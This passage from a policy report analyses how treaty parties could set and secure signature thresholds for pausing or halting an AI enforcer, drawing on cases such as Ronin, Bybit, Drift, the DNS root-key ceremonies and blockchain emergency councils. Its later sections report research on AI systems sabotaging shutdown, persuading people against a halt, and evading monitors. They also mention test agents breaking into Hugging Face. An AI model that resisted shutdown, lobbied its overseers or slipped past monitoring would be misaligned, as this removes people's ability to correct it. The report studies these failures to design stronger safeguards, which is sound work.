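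A single group key can enforce the same rule, but it takes more work. The parties could make the private key the sum of three secrets. They would split one among all 15 parties so that any ten can recover it, another among the bloc of six so that any four can, and the last among the bloc of nine so that any five can. Anyone missing one of the three secrets would learn nothing about their sum. FROST as published handles only a plain count, so engineers would have to adapt it and prove the new version secure. NIST's call accepts designs with other kinds of rules.

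With either method, the software would apply the rule as programmed, even if the treaty's text differed. The parties could reduce the risk of a mismatch by attaching a list of test cases to the treaty and checking that the enforcer gives the agreed answer to each. One test case could be the ten signatures that fail because only three come from the smaller bloc.

### What a halt order has to contain

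A valid signature on a shutdown order stays valid after the order is carried out. Suppose the parties halt the enforcer in March because of a software error, repair it and restart it in April. In May, State A could mount a replay attack by sending the March order again, ending enforcement without asking anyone.

A serial number on each order would prevent it if the enforcer accepted only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. The enforcer's record of that number would have to survive power cuts and repairs, since a chip restored to factory settings would accept the March order again. Aarne and Petrie assume similar protection against owners who try to roll their chips back to an older ruleset.

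A chip that was in storage in March never received the order and would still accept it in May. An expiry date on the order solves this if the chip has a reliable clock. But a faulty enforcer that controlled the clock could set it forward and reject every halt order as expired, so the enforcer should not control the clock. The enforcer could instead issue a new random number for the parties to include in each order, which would prove that the order was recent without a clock. This method suits routine instructions better than a halt, because a faulty enforcer might never issue the number.

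Expiry dates also stop someone from collecting signatures over a long period. Suppose five parties sign an order with no expiry date after a scare in March, three more sign after an unrelated incident in June, and another three sign in September. The order then has 11 signatures, even though the 11 parties may never have all wanted a halt at the same time. If each order expires after a week, all 11 must sign within that week. A shorter limit might leave too little time for governments that have to consult their ministers or parliaments.

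A party that changes its mind cannot take back a signature that others have already copied. FROST offers some protection because each response works only with one order and one group of signers. If one member of the group drops out, the others' responses are useless and the process has to start again.

The order should also name the treaty, the enforcer and the exact action, so that nobody can pass off a signature on a minor software repair as consent to a shutdown. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing, but this is hard to do if an attacker has taken over an official's computer. The screen may show a halt order while the official signs an instruction to lift the treaty's limits permanently. Each party should therefore read the text on a device that is not connected to the signing computer.

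### When a party joins, leaves or changes government

With separate signatures, a new party adds its public key to the enforcer's list, and the others delete the key of a party that leaves. If eight parties could edit this list, they could replace three opponents' keys with their own and sign as if they were 11. Replacing another party's key or lowering the threshold should therefore take at least as many approvals as a halt.

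With a group key, the parties would issue new shares to the new membership. They can change the threshold in the same way, but the cryptographic constraints differ for increases and decreases. Lowering the threshold from 11 to 8 requires at least 11 parties to cooperate, because a smaller group cannot use the key. This enforces the earlier recommendation that lowering q should need at least q parties.

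Raising the threshold from 8 to 11 is less secure because the private key stays the same, so any eight parties that secretly kept their old shares could still sign. The same problem arises when a great power's weight falls from four shares to two and it keeps copies of all four. To enforce such changes, the parties have to generate a new key and remove the old public key from every enforcer, which gives up the main advantage of a group key.

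A change of government can be harder to handle than a change of membership. After an ordinary election, the outgoing officials can use State A's old key to approve a new one. After a coup, the former officials may have fled with the old key, or the new rulers may have seized it. If two rival governments then claim to represent State A, the enforcer has no way to decide between them. If the other parties choose, they can pick a friendly signatory. They could instead suspend State A's key until the dispute is settled, which treats State A as a holdout and leaves 14 parties to supply the 11 signatures. A suspension shouldn't lower the threshold, or a group could make a halt easier by disputing other governments' legitimacy.

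Any such change takes effect only when it reaches the enforcer. If State A's deposed officials can block updates to some chips, their old key will keep working on those chips. Giving every public key an expiry date would limit how long they could use it, but a government that carelessly let its key expire would also lose its vote.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid halt order proves that someone used enough private keys, or enough shares of a single key, to approve its text. The parties may still have been wrong about the fault, for example because they all relied on the same misleading logs.

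The enforcer also cannot tell whether the signers were free to refuse. A minister who signs because State A has threatened an invasion produces the same signature as one who signs out of conviction. The treaty could require a waiting period before a halt takes effect, to give parties time to report a threat or a stolen key. But a faulty enforcer would keep running during that period, and a government under threat might be too frightened to report the threat.

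## Why the real threshold can differ from the written one

The real threshold is the size of the smallest coalition that can actually stop the enforcer, which may differ from the number written in the treaty. Even if a treaty requires 11 signatures for a halt and the enforcer checks each one correctly, a single government may still be able to stop the enforcer alone. Or 14 governments may want a halt and be unable to get one.

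*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to find the real threshold. An analyst lists every route to an action, including software updates, key recovery and emergency overrides, and works out who controls each thing a route needs. Parts under common control count as one. The result is a list of coalitions that could each cause the action, but only if all their members took part. When Wu and colleagues tried this on a protocol from their own company, the ordinary route needed five independent controllers, but a route that began with replacing a certificate needed only three. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that the method may miss hidden powers.

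Negotiators also need to know the size of the smallest group that can actually prevent a halt. Under a written rule of 11 out of 15, this blocking number should be 5. Lost keys, shared suppliers and control of buildings can change how many members it really takes to halt the system or to block a halt.

### Lost keys

In its 2025 online leadership election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) gave three trustees one part each of the key that would decrypt the result, and all three parts were necessary. One trustee lost his part. According to the association's statement, quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), nobody could then obtain or verify the outcome, so the association had to hold the election again.

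According to the announcement copied in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), the association had wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to decide the result or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun they required two of the three trustees, which still works if one key is lost but lets two trustees collude. If one of three trustees might be dishonest and another might lose a key, two is the only threshold that works.

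Suppose each of three trustees has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing their key. A rule that needs all three keys then fails 5.9 per cent of the time, and a rule that needs any two fails 0.12 per cent.

Lost keys make it harder for the treaty's parties to order a halt. If two of 15 parties lose their keys under an 11-signature rule, 11 of the remaining 13 must sign, so three refusals can block a halt. After five losses, only ten working keys remain, and the parties can't issue a valid order even if they all agree. They would have to stop the enforcer by some other means, if they had one.

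The IACR could not simply issue a new key, because members had already encrypted their votes with the old one. The parties to a treaty can replace a lost key if enough of them can still approve the replacement. If approval also takes 11 signatures, they have to act before the fifth loss. They could sign a harmless test order every few months to find out which keys still work. Turner reports for the news site Digit that the IACR's own remedies included clearer written procedures for trustees.

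A government that keeps three copies of its key is less likely to lose the ability to sign, which would have the same effect as refusing, but a thief is more likely to steal a copy and sign in bad faith without the government's knowledge.

### Several keys within one attacker's reach

Ronin is a digital currency network built for an online game. In 2022, moving money out of it required signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and gained control of those four validators.

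The attackers got the fifth signature by using an old permission. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator, had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf while the network was busy. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attackers used it to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed cryptocurrency, together worth roughly $600 million. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a customer could not make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea.

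The Ronin bridge's written threshold required an attacker to compromise five validators. Sky Mavis ran four, so even before November 2021, compromising two organisations, Sky Mavis and one partner, would have been enough. That month a partner let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, which reduced the number of organisations an attacker had to compromise to one.

States could drift into the same position. A small state might let an ally run its signing equipment during a crisis and never take it back, or several governments might buy their equipment from one manufacturer. An estimate of *a* therefore has to include every key a violator could reach, even when the key's owner is honest. Suppose the five expected bad-faith signers among the 15 parties could break into a contractor that looks after the keys of three others. Then *a* is 8, so a threshold of 8 no longer protects the treaty and would need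 to be raised to at least 9.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had required only five of nine validators to sign because some fell behind the network and could not sign in time. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. An attacker then needed eight keys, but two validators that fell behind could stop every withdrawal, and so could Sky Mavis alone. The company also planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100. Additional validators make theft harder only if their operators are independent of the existing ones.

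### Signers who approve something else

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit's wallet required three signatures, and three authorised people gave them, so the thieves didn't have to steal the signers' keys.

The signers in the Bybit hack thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed the expected transfer, but the signers' devices received a different order that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The page belonged to an outside supplier, and the attackers had reached it through the computer of one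 of the supplier's developers. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which supports the supplier's software, outside researchers found no flaw in the code that checks signatures.

The previous section recommended that each party read a halt order on a device separate from the computer that signs it. Bybit's experience suggests that this is not enough unless people can understand what the device displays. Rivas and colleagues compare how the true and false orders would have looked on typical signing devices, where the differences lay in long strings of code that a signer could easily overlook. A halt order needs to be short and plain enough for an official to check word by word.

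A deceived party counts towards a even though it acted in good faith. One false display can deceive every party that relies on it, so a may equal n, in which case no threshold helps. Adding signers helps only if they check separately. Suppose each signer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a false order and would then warn the others. Three signers checking separately would all miss it 51 per cent of the time, and 15 would all miss it 3.5 per cent of the time. If all 15 looked at the same convincing page and had no other way to check, they would be no more likely than three to catch the false order.

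The same trick could also raise b. Parties that meant to sign a halt order might sign something else, and the enforcer would reject the order they thought they had approved.

Signatures given well before an order is carried out can still count toward the threshold, as a theft in April 2026 appears to show. The target was Drift, a digital currency exchange with a five-person "Security Council", any two of whom could hand over administrative control immediately. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that an attacker misled two members into signing harmful orders in advance. The orders had no expiry date, so the attacker could hold them until a convenient moment. BlockSec, a security company, based this on public transaction records before Drift had published its own full account.

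Drift happened to replace a council member on 27 March, which made the collected signatures useless. By 30 March the attacker appears to have had two signers again. BlockSec suggests that the change of membership may have helped the attacker, since people expect unusual administrative requests during a handover. On 1 April the attacker took control and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, for a loss of about $285 million by BlockSec's count. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*, reports that industry experts suspected North Korea in this case too.

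With a one-week expiry period, an assessment of the real threshold has to cover only the parties an attacker could mislead within the same week, rather than over many years. Changes of government deserve particular care, because new officials will receive many unfamiliar requests and may not know which are normal.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* argues that a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the money. BlockSec makes the same point about Drift. Waiting a day for a genuine transfer would have done either company little harm, but delaying a justified halt order would leave a faulty AI enforcer running.

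### How custodians look after the internet's root key

The internet's naming system has the best-documented arrangement for sharing control of an important key. It translates names, such as web addresses, into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures let computers check that the answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with one private key, the root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, is responsible for the root key through an affiliate called PTI.

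The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff need three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the naming system. Each has a physical key to a deposit box at the site, and the box contains the cards that activate the device. The original design also gave seven other volunteers parts of a recovery key, any five of which could restore the root key from a backup.

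Every three months the staff and officers meet for a ceremony to produce the signatures for a later quarter. Schneier (2020) recounts in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* that everyone present checks each step and anyone can watch a live broadcast. At the end they seal the separate pieces and put them back in the safes.

The written threshold is three officers, but they cannot sign through the normal procedure without the staff who run the building. If the building's operator counts as one member, the smallest coalition that can sign this way has four. At a single site, five officers would have to be absent to prevent a ceremony, but the operator could prevent it alone by locking the door.

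In February 2020, staff had to postpone a root key signing key (KSK) ceremony in El Segundo because they discovered the day before that the lock on a safe had jammed. The officers had already travelled there. A locksmith took two days to drill the safe open, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), and the ceremony took place on 15 February. ICANN also had a complete second site available, as Davies pointed out at the time in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

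The broken lock had the same effect as a holdout, even though everyone was willing to sign. A treaty's estimate of b should therefore include faults in shared equipment, which can affect all the parties at once. The repair also showed that a site's operator can get into its own safes in a couple of days. The contents are protected from the operator largely because other people would notice.

The pandemic caused more serious trouble two months later. The naming system has something like a renewal rule, because each set of signatures expires. If nobody held another ceremony before then, computers that check the signatures would start to reject genuine answers. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages", with the worst case in July (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*).

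ICANN held its April 2020 key-signing ceremony with only a few staff present. Four officers had sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, and employees stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The Register (2020) reported that the participants produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when they could next meet properly.

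Both changes reduced the risk of a failed ceremony by weakening the protection against misuse. The device needed keys from three officers and ICANN's staff held keys from four, so ICANN could have met the requirement alone. The real threshold for that ceremony was one organisation, and outsiders had to rely on public scrutiny and on ICANN's honesty. The officers also gave up two chances to withhold consent, because one ceremony replaced three. If a treaty's parties approved three renewals at once during an emergency and a fault appeared in the second month, they would have to wait much longer for the next vote.

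ICANN can work this way because most internet operators trust it to run the buildings. Rival governments might not trust any single operator to do that. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a proposal from 2008, would have divided the root key itself among several operators and required some or all of them to take part in signing. No operator could have obtained the whole key by drilling into its own safe.

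### Two keys for a missile

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor missiles under a two-of-two rule. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles at bases in eastern England. A British officer had a key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer had another that armed the nuclear warhead. The two governments had agreed that any launch would require a joint decision.

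Each government that held a key also controlled part of the weapon. British crews operated the missiles on British soil, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. Each would have had trouble quickly replacing what the other controlled, so the written threshold of two was probably close to the real one. A signature offers weaker protection if the signer controls nothing else that the action needs.

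Under the missile launch arrangement, one partner acting in bad faith could not launch alone, but one partner who refused to take part could block a launch. This was suitable for a missile because it stayed on the ground if nobody acted, whereas an AI system that enforces a treaty has no such safe state.

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, discusses a fear that if a nuclear order needs more than one person's approval, an enemy could block it by killing one of the people who must approve it. He calls this a worthy consideration but points out that existing systems already use two- and even three-person rules. One answer he gives is to let one person decide alone in circumstances set out beforehand, so that an attacker would gain nothing by removing the other.

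A treaty could lower its halt threshold when parties become unreachable. If four of the 15 parties were cut off, the threshold might drop from 11 to 8, so that a faulty enforcer wouldn't keep running just because a war had cut communications. But a violator could exploit this clause by cutting off four of its opponents, so with five bad-faith signers the threshold should stay at six or more even in an emergency.

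### Who can cut the power

A party that controls the computers can shut down the enforcer without collecting any signatures. Suppose that the enforcer runs in one data centre in State B. State B can cut the electricity, so the real threshold for a shutdown is one. It can also block the connection that carries halt orders and keep a faulty enforcer running against the wishes of the other 14 parties. The other parties therefore have to rely on a single host both to keep the enforcer running and to let them halt it. Even a small neutral state may be an unsafe host, because a powerful neighbour could threaten it or occupy the site.

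Spreading the enforcer across several states removes the host's power to stop it alone. Many advanced AI systems already run on large numbers of machines, and as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." Spreading the enforcer out would also make an authorised halt harder for the parties, because the order has to take effect in several places.

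The outcome depends on how many copies the enforcer needs in order to work. Suppose that five states host one copy each.

| Copies the enforcer needs | Hosts that can stop it by cutting power | Hosts that can keep it running by blocking halt orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If an enforcer has five copies on separate hosts and can work from any one of them, it is very hard to switch off without authority, but one uncooperative host can keep it running despite an authorized shutdown order. If it needs all five copies, any host can end enforcement. Setting the number of signatures required for a shutdown involves the same trade-off. If the treaty requires 11 signatures but three hosts can together stop the system by cutting the power, the real threshold is three.

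For the enforcer to keep running when five hosts cut its power in bad faith, yet still stop when four hosts refuse to cut it, a treaty would need at least ten hosts and an enforcer that works only while at least five copies are running. Any six hosts could then stop it by cutting their power, and any five could keep it going. Ten data centres in ten countries would cost far more than one, and each would need guards and inspectors whom the other parties trusted. These figures also depend on the number of copies staying fixed, so a faulty enforcer that could copy itself elsewhere would change them without the parties' consent.

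Building enforcement into AI chips avoids part of the problem. A state that cuts the power to its own chips stops the computing along with the enforcement, so it gains no freedom to break the treaty. It would have to defeat the chips' protection instead. Control then lies with whoever can change the chips' software or supply chips without the enforcement mechanism.

Some proposals also let each state stop its rivals' computing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The threshold for stopping AI development would then be one party, regardless of how many were needed to stop the enforcer. A treaty that used both arrangements would have to state the two thresholds separately, or a party might think it had agreed only to a high threshold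 when it had also agreed to let any single party halt development.

Private companies could also be able to shut the system down. Axios describes a MuleSoft product that lets an operator stop one AI agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agents use. If a firm issued the credentials that let an enforcer disable chips, it could end enforcement by cancelling them, and any government able to give the firm orders could make it do so. The estimate of *a* would then have to include the firm's home state, even if that state had only one of 15 votes.

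A company's safety procedures could accidentally make the real threshold lower than the written one. After agents from its own tests broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default when a company is testing a new system. But if the same procedure covered a treaty enforcer, a violator could get the enforcer paused without any signatures by setting off an alarm and confusing the staff for half an hour.

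### An enforcer that influences the vote

A capable enforcer might argue its case as well as supply evidence when people are deciding whether to stop it. Governments would probably want it to answer questions about a disputed sanction, and the people who decide whether to sign would see its answers.

There is some evidence that AI systems could be good at this kind of persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But a person deciding whether to give to charity has less at stake than a government deciding whether to stop an enforcer, and usually has no advisers. A foreign ministry might be harder to persuade, especially if it knew that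 the system had an interest in the decision.

Still, the enforcer could prevent a halt by persuading only some of the parties. Suppose that 11 of 15 parties want to halt it, the other four refuse, and the enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of changing each supporter's mind. An 11-signature rule requires every supporter to sign, so the halt would succeed only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under an eight-signature rule. These figures assume that the parties decide independently. If one argument persuaded several of them at once, the lower threshold would offer less protection.

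Persuasion can also raise *a*. An intruder who had taken over a working enforcer could make it falsely confess to a fault, and the parties might find the confession very convincing. The body that advises the parties on a halt should therefore not use the enforcer, or a copy of the same model, to help write its advice.

An AI system might also interfere with the shutdown after the parties had approved it. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve simple maths problems on a simulated computer and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. Rates varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions. Some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, in one case 97 per cent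 of the time.

Researchers disagree about why the models did this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated a version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They concluded that the models they examined were confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to preserve themselves. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Clearer instructions also made a difference in the Palisade researchers' tests, but some models continued to interfere.

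The experiments are a poor guide to how often a treaty enforcer would resist shutdown. The task was artificial, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the models could reach the shutdown mechanism, which a competent designer would prevent. But even if confusion explains the resistance, it is still a concern here, because a treaty enforcer would have one standing instruction to punish violations and another to obey a halt order, and the two would conflict whenever the parties stopped it in the middle of a sanction. The Palisade team also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the operator's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. A treaty's rules would most naturally go in the standing instructions.

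Monitoring might catch an enforcer that had begun to interfere, but current methods miss a lot. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

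If the enforcer successfully interferes with a shutdown order, it can block the shutdown no matter how many parties vote for it. In the earlier example, with nine votes needed and each party right 70 per cent of the time, the parties failed to halt a faulty enforcer 13 per cent of the time. If the enforcer could also defeat one valid order in ten, the failure rate would rise to 22 per cent. Lowering the threshold to six would reduce it only to about 10 per cent and would cause far more wrongful halts. Moving the power supply and the signature check beyond the enforcer's control would help more than changing q.

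## Different thresholds for pausing, restarting and removing

The report has so far assumed that a halt order stops the enforcer until the parties choose to restart it. A treaty could also allow short pauses, which need less agreement because a mistaken pause does less harm. In the earlier example of 15 fallible parties, the best threshold was nine when a failed halt was 20 times as bad as a wrongful one. If a wrongful pause did a fiftieth of the harm of a wrongful halt, and a justified pause prevented as much damage as a justified halt, a failed pause would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful one and the best threshold would fall to six.

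Some faults also need a response before a large majority can sign. Suppose an intruder takes over the enforcer on a Saturday and starts disabling data centres that hospitals use. Four governments might be able to sign a pause within hours, while 11 might need days, and the damage would continue until the eleventh signed.

### Emergency stops on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single operator is supposed to control. Many still have emergency powers because thieves often exploit faults in their software. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of these, and they studied 52 interventions closely.

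The speed of a response depended on who could order it. Fixed groups of key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes of the wider community took days or weeks. The votes had the highest average success, at 88 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for councils and 38 per cent for key holders. But there were only five votes, and in some a smaller group had already frozen the money. When thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, the network's validators froze $162 million by refusing to process the thieves' transactions. A later vote, with 90.9 per cent of the voting stake in favour, authorised the recovery.

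Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80 per cent of the losses. Elem and Talmon fit these losses to a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, which has such a heavy tail that the average past loss is little help in predicting the next one. They cite a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation, but in the usual form of that test, a value that low is evidence against the fit. Whether or not the power law fits, the losses are highly concentrated, so an emergency power is most useful in a rare disaster.

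Narrow interventions did no worse than broad ones. Freezing particular accounts or features had an average success of 43.5 per cent and a median containment time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4 per cent and 114 minutes for stopping a whole application or network. But operators may save complete stops for the worst attacks, so narrow measures might not have worked in every case. Narrow measures can also fail. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but 78.5 per cent of the funds still escaped because the thief had authorised another address to move them.

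The narrowest pause a treaty could allow would suspend only the disputed sanction, such as the one on State A's data centre. That would be enough if the error affected only State A, but the enforcer could make the same mistake about State C the next day.

The blockchain evidence has serious limits as a guide to how states would behave. The attackers were mostly outsiders with no say in the emergency response, while a treaty violator has a vote and allies. A theft is also easier to recognise than a wrongful sanction. Because the study starts from attacks, it cannot show how often a group would pause a working system for its own benefit.

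The study's cost model also treats the disruption from a stop as a one-time event, so a three-hour pause counts as no more disruptive than a one-hour pause. That may be reasonable for a payment network, but every extra hour without enforcement gives a treaty violator more time to act.

### A council that can freeze but not release

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has an elected Security Council of 12 people. According to Code4rena's *The Security Council Elections within the Arbitrum DAO*, at least nine must agree to an emergency action, for instance when users' money is at risk. Routine changes used to require seven signatures. ChainSecurity reviewed a proposal to raise this to nine as well, and the voting site Tally lists the proposal as executed.

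In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether stolen from the Kelp DAO project. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued this at about a quarter of the $292 million taken. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to the night of 21 April, but The Block had reported it early that morning. The council temporarily changed Arbitrum's software to let itself act as if it were the thief, moved the money to a frozen address, and then restored the software. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance.

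A small body could therefore act quickly without deciding what should finally happen to the money. But in a reply to the notice, Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council could use the same mechanism to impersonate any address, and that nothing in it limited the council to recovering stolen funds. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act. A treaty could answer Greenfield's objection by allowing a small group to send the enforcer only a fixed pause order, with no power to change its software.

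Arbitrum's three-quarters threshold would be too high for the 15-party treaty, because four holdouts could block even an emergency pause. Arbitrum can require nine of 12 signatures partly because it expects its council members to cooperate. Under its guidance in *Security Council Members*, they should be reachable in an emergency and take part in security drills. Rival governments may refuse to sign even when they can be reached.

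### Pauses with time limits

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes limits on how long people could stop automated systems that run buildings, electricity grids and traffic signals. Engineers on duty could stop a system for up to four hours if they saw an immediate danger. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service quality crossed agreed limits. A civic board with community members could impose a hold of up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm, with a public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

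During each stop, the system would switch to a simpler mode that its operators had already tested. Traffic signals, for example, would follow a fixed timetable with regular crossing times for pedestrians. In Mushkani's simulations, this cut pedestrians' median wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added six seconds to vehicles' average delay.

The simulations used invented data and did not include anyone who wanted to misuse the override. They suggest that a simpler mode can correct a badly designed controller, but they don't show how often people would pause a good one. The time limits still suit the treaty problem well, because they are shortest for the people who can act fastest.

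### A staged rule for 15 parties

Suppose any four of the 15 parties can pause the enforcer for 72 hours, eight can extend the pause by 30 days, and ten can remove the enforcer permanently. The table shows how many unreliable parties each step can tolerate.

| Step | Signatures | Bad-faith signers it can withstand | Holdouts it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for 72 hours | 4 | 3 | 11 |
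| Extend by 30 days | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Remove | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The thresholds for the second and third steps are within the range of 6 to 11 that works with five bad-faith signers and four holdouts. The threshold for the first step, a pause, is below that range, so a hostile bloc of five can order one at any time. It is set this low to allow a quick response, and the time limit on a pause is meant to contain the damage.

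The time limit does little if the bloc can pause the enforcer again. Four of its members could sign a new order every 72 hours, and enforcement would never resume. The bloc would have ended enforcement without the eight signatures needed for an extension or the ten needed for removal.

Suppose instead that each party may sign only one emergency pause a year. The bloc has five signatures and a pause uses four, so it can order one three-day pause on its own. A second would need three signers from outside the bloc. Even all 15 parties together could order only three pauses a year, or nine days.

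The year should be any 12-month period, not a calendar year. Otherwise the bloc could pause the enforcer for six days in a row, using the last three days of December and the first three of January.

The yearly limit also reduces the effect of honest mistakes. If all 15 parties assessed a working enforcer and each was right 70 per cent of the time, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least four would wrongly see a fault. With 90 per cent accuracy, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent. A low pause threshold therefore needs either fairly accurate parties or some evidence beyond their opinions, such as a test case that the enforcer has misclassified.

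But a party that has signed a pause cannot help with a second emergency that year. If the hostile bloc has used four signatures and four other parties are holdouts, seven signatures remain, enough for only one more pause. The treaty could return the signatures whenever eight parties extend a pause, since that many agree there may be a real problem. The hostile bloc has only five members, so it could not get its signatures back alone.

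Another safeguard would raise the threshold after each failed alarm. The first pause in any 12 months might take four signatures, and later ones six unless the parties had extended the first. This would again limit the bloc to three days, and honest parties could still respond to a second fault. However, a bloc of six could pause the enforcer indefinitely, whereas the personal limit would still hold that bloc to three days.

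The power to pause could also have an end date. ENS DAO, which governs a naming service on Ethereum, has an emergency council that can cancel decisions members have approved. Attackers who captured the council could cancel any decision to remove it, so ENS DAO lets anyone end the council's power after two years. In a treaty, a pause should likewise never prevent the parties from voting to change the pause rule.

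A power to pause can also expire too soon. Balancer, a digital currency exchange, let its operators pause each pool of money only for a fixed period after the pool launched. When thieves struck in November 2025, the operators could still pause newer pools but not some older ones, whose periods had ended. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the software has passed security checks, and requiring regular reapproval of emergency councils. A treaty could have the parties renew the four-party pause every two years, with the pause threshold rising if they failed to agree.

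### What a violator could do in three days

A planned pause is more useful to a violator than an unexpected failure, because the violator can have its chips, data and software ready. If State A has 100,000 AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could do about 10²⁵ operations in a 72-hour pause. If the treaty caps a training run at 10²⁴ operations, State A could do about ten times the permitted amount. If the cap is 10²⁶, it could do only about a tenth of the permitted amount, but it might save its progress and continue during the next pause.

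Copying a finished model could take much less time and equipment than training one. Aarne and Petrie note that a violator would have to compromise many chips to break limits on AI development, but might need to compromise only one to get a powerful model out of the controlled system. If a pause lifted the restrictions on copying, the violator might not have to compromise any. Restarting the enforcer would stop further training on the controlled chips but would not bring back a model that the violator had already copied elsewhere.

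In the worst case, a violator gains a decisive advantage or causes a catastrophe before the others can respond. Aarne and Petrie reasoned in April 2025 that if detection were almost immediate, the violator would have to do this within perhaps a few hours, which did not seem particularly plausible to them. If a 72-hour pause also stopped detection, the violator would have far longer. Negotiators would have to repeat the assessment as AI improved, and shorten the pause if their conclusion changed.

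But a shorter pause leaves less time to investigate. In May 2026, Arbitrum's council took about 66 hours to get from the first report of a software flaw to a finished repair, according to a second notice, also called *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The council may not have hurried, since no money was at risk, but it had only one flaw to fix and no suspected member to question. Fifteen governments could easily need more than three days to decide whether State A was telling the truth.

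### Restarting automatically or by vote

After 72 hours, the enforcer could restart automatically unless eight parties extended the pause, or it could stay off until enough parties voted to restart it. Like a renewal rule, a restart vote could leave the enforcer off because some parties cannot vote.

| Restart rule | What keeps the enforcer off after 72 hours | The same with two parties unreachable |
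|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 8 signatures | 8 signatures |
| Vote of 8 | 8 refusals | 6 refusals |
| Vote of 10 | 6 refusals | 4 refusals |

If a restart took ten votes, the bloc of five could pause the enforcer and then keep it off whenever two other parties were unreachable. The bloc could even try to cut those two parties off. Automatic restart prevents this, because the bloc needs three more signatures to keep the enforcer off, however many parties are unreachable.

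Automatic restart also suits enforcement that runs on the chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. An owner who wanted the pause to continue could block an order to restart in the same way. If the pause order contained its end time, the chip would resume enforcement without another message.

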